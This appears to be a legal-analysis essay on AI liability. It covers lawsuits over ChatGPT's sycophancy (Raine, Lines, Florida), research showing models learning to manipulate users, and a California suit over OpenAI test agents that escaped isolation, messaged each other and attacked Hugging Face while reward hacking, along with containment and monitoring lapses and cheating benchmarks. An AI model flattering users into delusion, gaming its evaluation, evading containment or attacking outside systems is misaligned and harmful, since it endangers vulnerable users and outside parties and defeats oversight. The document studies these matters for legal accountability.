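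In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help if people come to regret advice they enjoyed at the time. But long-term satisfaction is a proxy objective too, and someone a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may stay satisfied for weeks. In its second account, OpenAI proposed a better remedy, saying it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics looked good.

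### Experiments that reward approval

Researchers had produced similar behavior in the laboratory a few months earlier. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on approval from users simulated by another model, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some of the trained models encouraged users' harmful habits, and some confirmed bookings that had failed.

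The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If a model manipulated that 2% in 80% of their conversations, a reviewer who read 100 random conversations should expect to find only one or two bad ones. Adding safety training or using another model to filter the training data helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

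In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou had small open models compete to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They then trained the models on the versions the audiences preferred.

| Task | Gain from training | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Winning votes | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
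| Attracting engagement | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. The last figure is a relative increase, possibly from a low rate, so it is less dramatic than it looks. Simulated audiences may be easier or harder to fool than people, and small models from 2024 and 2025 are a weak guide to how current products behave. Still, these experiments show that deception can emerge from an innocent objective, which is the step a court might otherwise find hardest to believe.

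Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. Flattery therefore raised users' approval while working against their interests, as in the worked example, although a quarrel with a friend is much less serious than the injuries in the lawsuits.

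### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger, and that it broke California's unfair competition law. The Florida Attorney General's Office's own *Complaint* (2026) quotes passages in which ChatGPT told Adam that it would not try to talk him out of his feelings, and later wrote a suicide note for him.

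The parents allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about suicide twice, in May 2024 and February 2025, to keep users engaged. They say Adam's messages rose from a few dozen a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and that the share mentioning self-harm rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures are consistent with their theory, but Adam may also have written more because he was becoming more desperate. In October 2025 the parents changed their allegation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. To prove that, they would need evidence that people at OpenAI understood the danger to users like Adam when the company changed the rules.

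OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer in November 2025. It said that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, which required a parent's permission and forbade users to ask for help in harming themselves. The directions to seek help are relevant evidence of care, but they are less persuasive if, as the parents allege, the chatbot recommended a hotline and then continued the same conversation. The terms of use are a weaker defense, because a company that serves hundreds of millions of people should expect some to be teenagers in distress who ignore the terms.

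### Lines v. OpenAI

Lawyers for Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, set out his case in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated July 1, 2026. Lines survived a suicide attempt on March 28, 2025. In the weeks before it, he had come to believe that he was Jesus Christ. When he worried that this was a delusion, ChatGPT suggested that it was a "divine calling." It later wrote to him in the voice of Jesus, and when he said he wanted to come home, it replied, "Then come."

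Most of Lines's seven claims concern defective design, failure to warn and negligence. He alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to hold users' attention by remembering personal details, imitating human warmth, flattering people and ending replies with questions that invited another message. The conversations are good evidence that the model behaved this way with him, but much weaker evidence that anyone designed it to. A model trained on user approval could learn to ask such questions even if no engineer wanted users to stay longer. Whether anyone intended the behavior hardly matters for strict liability, because Lines need only show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits.

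The difference matters for punitive damages. Lines alleges conscious disregard for users' safety, the same standard that doubled Kaley's award against Meta and YouTube. Much of his evidence about what OpenAI knew dates from after his injury.

| Date | Evidence of notice | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Staff objected that OpenAI had cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week | Ten months before |
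| March 21, 2025 | OpenAI published research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness | One week before |
| April 27, 2025 | OpenAI saw that its latest update was misbehaving | One month after |
| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked less reliably in long conversations | Five months after |
| October 2025 | OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | Seven months after |

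The rushed testing is the best early evidence, but it shows that OpenAI accepted risk in general, not that it knew the model would endorse delusions. The October estimate of 0.07% comes to about 560,000 of roughly 800 million weekly users, although Tech Justice Law puts the number at 800,000. The estimate is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew in March, but it would be far more useful to someone hurt later by a model that OpenAI had left unchanged.

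Lines attempted suicide four weeks before the April update, and Adam Raine died two weeks before it. The training signal that the update added from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore cannot have caused either injury. Lines relies on OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed" toward disingenuous support, but that admission was about the update. He will have to prove that earlier versions were dangerously flattering too. His own conversations with ChatGPT support that, and if he is right, OpenAI did not solve the problem by restoring the previous version.

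A later change may help Lines show that a safer design was possible. In October 2025, after OpenAI had revised how ChatGPT handled distress, he again asked to speak with God. ChatGPT replied that it could not "role-play or impersonate a divine being." California courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, but they have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). This is another reason strict liability suits a plaintiff who cannot show what the engineers were thinking.

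One of the other negligence claims looks weaker because it relies partly on a California law that took effect in January 2026, months after ChatGPT gave Lines the medical advice he complains about. That law prohibits AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals. Lines also cites a statute that bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that it did not cause the harm at all, and its answer in *Raine* suggests that this will be its main defense.

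### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida relies on many injuries, from false legal citations to mass shootings, and flattery is only part of its case.

The Florida Attorney General's Office makes the most direct claim about money, alleging that ChatGPT's agreeableness draws people into longer conversations, which give OpenAI training data, sell subscriptions and raise the company's market value. Its best example is Allan Brooks, a Canadian who became convinced that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the conversations and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.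 When ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, he bought one immediately.

That clearly links a delusion to a payment, but for only one customer. Florida's figure that ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no" is much weaker evidence. "Yes" is often the correct answer, and people who ask for help with a task usually want ChatGPT to agree to do it. The figure would need to be compared with what an honest adviser would have said in the same conversations.

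Florida calls flattery a feature that OpenAI "designed to manipulate users," while OpenAI attributes it to a badly balanced reward. The state does not have to settle this dispute for its consumer protection claims. Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and its law counts a violation as willful if the defendant knew *or should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. "Willful" normally describes intent, but here it also covers something close to negligence. If a jury found 75,000 violations, the number in New Mexico's case against Meta, the maximum penalty would be $750 million.

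The case has so far been mostly about which court should hear it. Florida argues that OpenAI's collection of data from young children breaks a federal privacy law and is therefore unfair under state law. The defendants moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September the federal court sent it back to state court because it lacked jurisdiction over state claims of this kind (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

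On September 28, Uthmeier asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails set by third parties (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He argues that the company cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request covers far more than flattery. Judge Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms partly because New Mexico's requests were vague, and a demand for "guardrails" is open to the same objection. An order to test each new model for sycophancy, and to stop rewarding approval if its rate rises, would be much easier to enforce.

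OpenAI's defenses in three other suits, over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, include the arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The second argument is somewhat persuasive when a gunman asks how a pistol works, since he could have read a manual. It does not apply to flattery, because a chatbot that tells a man he is divine has not given him factual information.

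### Whether longer conversations pay

Florida and Lines both describe OpenAI as a company that profits from attention, like Meta. The comparison is imperfect. A social media company can show another advertisement whenever someone scrolls further, but ChatGPT carried no advertisements in early 2025, and OpenAI pays for the computing behind each reply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company one cent. A user who receives 300 replies a month costs the company $3 and leaves it $17. One who receives 1,500 costs $15 and leaves $5. If the lighter user stays six months, the company keeps $102, and the heavier user would have to stay 21 months to leave it more. Long conversations make the company money only if they lead people to subscribe, keep subscribing or choose a more expensive plan.

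Claimants will therefore need evidence about retention and upgrades as well as time spent. Testers of the April update were reportedly more likely to return each day, which is some evidence of retention. Users also showed their attachment to GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. Many protested, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. The financial argument has become easier to make since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, because advertising gives the company a direct reason to want more conversation, although it cannot explain what the company did in 2025.

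The lack of profit matters most for disgorgement, which requires a defendant to give up its gains. Negligence and product liability depend on the injury, so a company can be liable for a dangerous feature even if the feature lost money.

### Publishers, products and speech

OpenAI has a weaker Section 230 defense than Meta, because the statute covers only what other people post and ChatGPT writes its own replies. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from text that other people wrote, but nobody else wrote the messages telling Lines that he was consecrated. Courts in the social media cases struggled to separate the design of a feed from the posts in it, and that difficulty largely disappears here.

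Another defense is that ChatGPT is a service or a source of ideas, not a product, so strict product liability does not apply. A further defense is that its replies are speech under the First Amendment. In the shooting litigation, a victim's widow has argued that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so neither issue was finally decided. The distinction between defects and ideas is harder to apply to flattery than to a missing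 age check, because flattery consists of what the chatbot says. Plaintiffs can reply that they object to a training method that favors agreement with users, whatever their opinions.

### Proving that the replies caused the harm

Causation may decide these cases. Courts have better evidence about ChatGPT than they had about social media, because its logs record every message a person received and when. Experts could also send Lines's messages to a version of the model trained without approval signals and compare the replies to see how much training on those signals changed what ChatGPT wrote. But this comparison could not show what Lines would have done after reading different replies.

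OpenAI can point to other causes. Lines had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and a past brain injury, and in February 2025 he was removed from a flight during a manic episode, before the conversations in which ChatGPT endorsed his delusions. He answers that before that spring he had never had an episode that intense or thought about suicide. As in Kaley's case, he needs to prove only that the product was a substantial factor in his harm. Messages that encouraged a man in crisis on the day of his suicide attempt are stronger evidence of this than hours spent on a feed.

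Statistics are weaker evidence for the plaintiffs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With so many users in danger, some would die even if ChatGPT helped most of them. Florida cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who used ChatGPT more over four weeks were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, not how much they used ChatGPT, so people may have used it more because they were already lonely.

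Like Meta, OpenAI could produce better evidence with its own experiments. It already runs short trials before releasing updates, so it would mainly need to run them longer and measure users' well-being as well as their approval.

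## California v. OpenAI: agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. California sued OpenAI in November over this attack and others like it. Hugging Face was a bystander to the test, unlike the plaintiffs who blame ChatGPT for injuries, who were customers or relatives of customers. OpenAI had also never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

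### What the agents were trying to achieve

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI switched off some safeguards because a model that refuses to attack anything will score badly however skilled it is. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

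Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reported in August that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck got past their isolation, found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The unreleased research model was the main one involved. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6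 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included that check in its version of the test, so the attack did not raise the scores of the hundreds of agents involved.

The attack was reward hacking, and it served nobody's interest. Meta earned money when its feed kept teenagers awake, but OpenAI gained no revenue from the attack. Legal theories about disloyal profit are therefore hard to apply.

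The outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could redact what they published. They did not examine the company's safeguards or its response, which are the subjects that matter most in court. OpenAI is the main public source on both subjects.

### What changes when the harm comes from a test

Strict product liability applies to companies that put a product on the market. Florida included such a claim in its June suit over ChatGPT, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reported, but the doctrine is a poor fit for an internal experiment. The test setting also leaves OpenAI with fewer defenses, because Hugging Face had not accepted ChatGPT's terms of use and OpenAI cannot blame a user for misusing the model.

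Pennsylvania's attorney general joined 14 others in a letter accusing OpenAI of possible violations of consumer protection and privacy laws. His office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. A lawsuit that relied on the word "released" would be easy to attack.

Another form of strict liability protects bystanders from abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, which remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. OpenAI's own experiments suggest that testing models does not fit this description. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and software that customers of its coding product use, the rate at which they compromised outside systems could fall by more than 99%. If ordinary precautions work that well, this kind of strict liability is harder to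 justify, but negligence is easier to prove.

OpenAI can argue that those precautions would have spoiled a test of what the models could do without them. That is a good reason not to block the agents' attempts, but it does not explain why nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer, a model that checks other models' risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it examined. If the reviewer had only alerted staff, it would not have affected what the test measured.

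Hugging Face could sue for negligence itself, but California courts rarely let a business recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near a huge gas leak. Unlike the state, Hugging Face would probably need to show damage to its property or rely on another kind of claim.

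### Which claims need knowledge or deception

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16. He relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers harm to the whole community. New Mexico won the same kind of nuisance claim against Meta.

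| Claim | What the state must show | Knowledge or deception |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law | Depends on the other law |
| Unfair practice | Under a common test, the harm outweighs the benefits | Neither |
| Fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | Deception, but no intent to deceive |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | Carelessness may be enough |

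California's computer crime statute, for example, punishes people who *knowingly* enter computers without permission. To base an unlawful-practice claim on it, the state would have to prove that somebody knew. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized," but employees would have known this only if they read it. OpenAI kept such records and could have checked them, so they are better evidence of negligence than of knowledge.

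The unfairness claim requires a court to weigh the value of the testing, which is considerable because OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards its public models need. But as with Rite Aid's cameras, the fair comparison is between the harm and what the company would have lost by taking more care, which here is mostly the cost of closer monitoring and some delay.

Bonta's fraud claim depends least on whether anyone could have predicted the attack. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI gave that assurance, the state needs to show only that the oversight was not constant. A promise of constant oversight is specific enough to be proved false, although OpenAI could argue that a promise of "robust" monitoring is too vague.

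The nuisance claim has two difficulties. The first is that OpenAI may ask for the standard used in California's lead paint litigation, where the courts required proof that the manufacturers had promoted paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard. The state can reply that the paint companies were liable for what their customers did with the paint, whereas OpenAI was running these agents itself. The second is that Hugging Face is one private company. Bonta argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk next time, which would make the danger public, but this argument relies on future harm that is less certain.

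Several of these claims do not require knowledge, but Bonta alleges it throughout, accusing OpenAI of "knowingly developing" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Proving knowledge would still help him, because California judges consider willfulness when they set penalties.

### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports the allegation that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents that Bonta describes, including ones in which agents attacked a software repository and took data from Australian government websites.

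The gap between 80 and 27 does not prove deception by itself, though it looks bad. Whether OpenAI deceived anyone depends on what it had promised to disclose, whether it presented the 27 as a complete list, and how serious the other incidents were. Seriousness could vary widely, because an agent that briefly reaches a forbidden web page and one that copies personnel records could both count as a loss of control. The dates matter too, because an incident in August cannot have warned anyone about an attack in July, although it can still support an order to prevent future incidents.

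The state is also using a number that OpenAI supplied, which might lead other companies to count less carefully. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that their own report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and they wrote that this concern partly influenced how they drafted and edited it. The concern is legitimate, but it is a better argument for requiring every developer to report such incidents than for being lenient with one that reported some of them.

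### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed." That description is probably true and supports OpenAI's position on intent, but the company's account of the preceding weeks helps it much less.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What OpenAI did |
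|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 and 6 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | It shut the service down, blocked the routes it knew about and tightened access |
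| July 7 | Those fixes were in place | It resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | It began stopping the test runs, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The main attack ran from July 11 to 13. Bonta alleges that OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its technical report, however, OpenAI credits its own alert and says it then informed Hugging Face. A court may have to resolve that conflict. In either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack in progress, and Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16.

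OpenAI's best defense is that no single person in charge knew all the facts. California's Civil Code limits that defense by treating a principal as having notice of whatever its agent (here, a person acting for the principal) knows and should, with ordinary care, have passed on. Security staff who find AI agents escaping their isolation should surely tell the people who decide whether to restart the test.

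The evidence of negligence is therefore strong, but recklessness is a closer question. OpenAI's response to the compromise suggests that it cared about the risk. Over July 5 and 6 it repaired what it understood, and on July 6 it told the supplier of the affected software about the flaw. However, responders had traced the June 27 activity to agents that were using the service to exchange messages, and the company let that run continue. It also took a large risk with other people's computers by restarting the tests two days after finding a serious compromise, without learning how far the agents' cooperation had gone.

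OpenAI also found that in May, agents in a separate training experiment had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without permission. It has no evidence that this was linked to the July attack. If staff knew about the unauthorized use at the time, harm to Hugging Face in particular was foreseeable. If they discovered it only during the later investigation, a review of the records in June could have revealed it sooner.

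### Whether a problem that every laboratory shares is an excuse

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories have found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The reply could mean that the state is treating OpenAI unfairly, or that OpenAI behaved no worse than a reasonable developer.

The objection about fairness has little legal force, just as a speeding driver cannot avoid a fine by pointing to faster cars. Four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same statute that month, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They cite several incidents, including a false report that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must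 show that they lost money or property, so their case could fail without a ruling on the companies' conduct.

Courts have long been skeptical of the argument that everyone else was equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. The federal appeals court in *Robare* rejected a similar argument from the investment advisers, who had relied on industry practice.

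OpenAI's statement may even hurt its case. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI had too, and could expect its agents to look for ways to cheat. In its own technical report, OpenAI described reward hacking as a long-standing problem present in all current frontier models.

The comparison with the tugs is limited because radios existed and worked, whereas Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits allege that no reliable method exists for controlling these systems. If they are right, failing to train agents that never cheat does not by itself make OpenAI negligent. The state has a stronger case on containment, monitoring, or the decision to restart the test. Other laboratories' difficulties with reward hacking do not explain why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

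### What published tests showed before and after the attack

Two months before the attack, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published measurements of specification gaming in eight settings. In one, a model acting as a customer service agent could withhold a link for rating its work from angry customers. In another, a model could invent a summary of an article missing from its files.

The team also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Developers who used such training on models that write code therefore had public evidence that it could make cheating more common.

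The researchers also tested a simple precaution, letting the model skip a task it could not do. In the setting with the missing article, this reduced gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well for programming tasks. OpenAI later identified difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as a main cause of the July attack, so this result is more useful to the state than the overall rates. It suggests a specific precaution OpenAI could have tried, though it might not have worked on much more persistent agents.

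*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine newer agents in September. Most of its tests give an agent a hard assignment that calls for honest work and leave a clue that leads to the answer. Finding the clue does not count as cheating, but deliberately opening the answer does. The overall cheating rate averages ten categories, one of which measures flattery by a different method.

| Agent | Overall | Tedious calculations | Software engineering |
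|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 100% | 15% |

These results came too late to put OpenAI on notice in July, and they cover later models, but they would count against a developer in a future case. They also show that the rate depends heavily on the setup. When Phan and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with general-purpose agent software instead of Meta's own, its average rate, excluding the flattery category, rose from 41.6% to 96.6%.

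### Why an average rate does not make a particular harm foreseeable

The cheating in these tests mostly consisted of opening a file or using a forbidden tool. An agent that reads a rival's answers will not necessarily attack another company, so a cheating rate of 72% does not prove that such an attack was predictable.

Suppose two models have the same published cheating rate, 50% of tests. When the first cheats, it always copies answers it finds in its own workspace. The second usually does the same, but once in every 1,000 times it cheats, it breaks into somebody else's computer. A company that runs 20,000 agents should expect no break-ins from the first model and about ten from the second. These numbers are invented, but real models with the same average rate can differ in this way.

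A low average can make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose a model cheats only 1% of the time, and one in 100 of those cheats is a break-in. Each agent then has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking into another system. With 20,000 agents acting independently, the chance of at least one break-in is about 86%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and they did not act independently, because one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others. A developer therefore needs to know how often its agents cheat, what the worst cheating looks like, and how many agents it will run.

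California courts ask whether a kind of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred, not whether the defendant could have foreseen every detail. Much therefore depends on how a lawyer describes the harm. Bonta can describe it as agents entering outside computers without permission, which was easy to foresee by July, while OpenAI can describe it as hundreds of supposedly isolated agents organizing a joint attack over several days, which was not easy to foresee. One of the outside investigators titled her account of the incident, published in Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

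The broader description is fairer here, because one agent would have done Hugging Face much the same harm as 700. An outside expert's surprise is also weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected after the events of May and June. Those warnings involved OpenAI's own models and systems, and some came during the same test, so they are far better evidence of foreseeability than any published average. The published rates are most useful for showing that OpenAI should have taken the warnings seriously.

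### What the state could win

California is asking for court orders, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The size of the penalty depends mainly on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. If each of the 700 attacking agents counted, it would be $3.5 million. In deception cases, California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a false statement. With a million recipients, the maximum would be $5 billion.

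The largest possible penalty therefore comes from what OpenAI said about its testing, and has little to do with how much damage the agents did. A company that had made no promises about safety would face a much smaller maximum penalty. This gives developers a reason to say less about their precautions, unless another law requires them to disclose those precautions.

Profits may be hard to find, since nobody paid to use the research model. The state could try to recover what OpenAI earned from customers who relied on its assurances, or argue that the company saved money by monitoring too little. Neither amount would be easy to calculate.

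Court orders could do more good, as long as they are specific. An order to stop agents from reward hacking would require something no laboratory knows how to do. A judge could instead order OpenAI to monitor every test of this kind as it runs, stop the test when agents leave their isolation, and notify any outside organization whose systems they enter. OpenAI says it is already separating its test systems more thoroughly and expanding its monitoring, so it may argue that no order is needed. The state can reply that OpenAI also made repairs on July 5 and 6, and that the attack on Hugging Face began within a week.

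## Who answers for a program's acts: an airline chatbot, a trading program and hiring software

When an employee misleads a customer, the law usually treats the employee's act as the employer's. Software is not an employee, so courts need another way to connect a program's acts to a person or firm that can be sued. Lawyers call this *attribution*. It is fairly easy when a company puts a chatbot on its own website, but harder when a claim depends on what somebody knew, or when one company builds the program and another uses it.

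### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

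In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

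Some lawyers want to make advanced AI systems legal persons, and the European Parliament once recommended exploring the idea. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) recount in *Operational Agency* that EU advisory bodies rejected it because the companies behind a program could use its legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. Air Canada's argument would have had that effect, leaving Moffatt with a claim against a program that had no money.

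Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless, as well as responsible for what its chatbot said, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not discuss how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, because it had given him no information about that. This is a fair way to treat a company that offers no evidence, but it leaves open what would happen if a company proved it had tested its chatbot thoroughly.

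A Georgia court considered such evidence in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), after ChatGPT made false statements about a radio host. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) notes that both decisions treated the program's words as the company's own. But the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It would not hold a developer liable merely for releasing a system known to make mistakes, and it gave weight to warnings and efforts to reduce errors.

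### A trading program that sold at 250 times the market price

Moffatt did not need to prove that anyone at Air Canada knew the answer was wrong. But knowledge was essential in a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades that three programs produced together in April 2017.

1. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program. That program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers, and it stopped placing new orders.
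2. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that set its prices from the best orders on the exchange. When it found too few, it fell back on a price that its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
3. The exchange's software used the available orders to judge whether customers could repay what they had borrowed. It concluded that two of them could not, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's.

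B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. In Singapore, a court may also do so if the other side did not know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. The doctrine was hard to apply here because no human on either side knew about the contracts when the software made them.

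In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Chief Justice Menon wrote that Quoine had to show that Boonen knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and that he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To have the necessary knowledge, he would have had to foresee what Menon called a "perfect storm" of events. The majority also held that the borrowers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 therefore won its contract claim.

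The majority also considered what Boonen knew after the day he wrote the code. If he had learned of the fault before the trades and left the software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted. Notice played a similar role in the cases against Meta.

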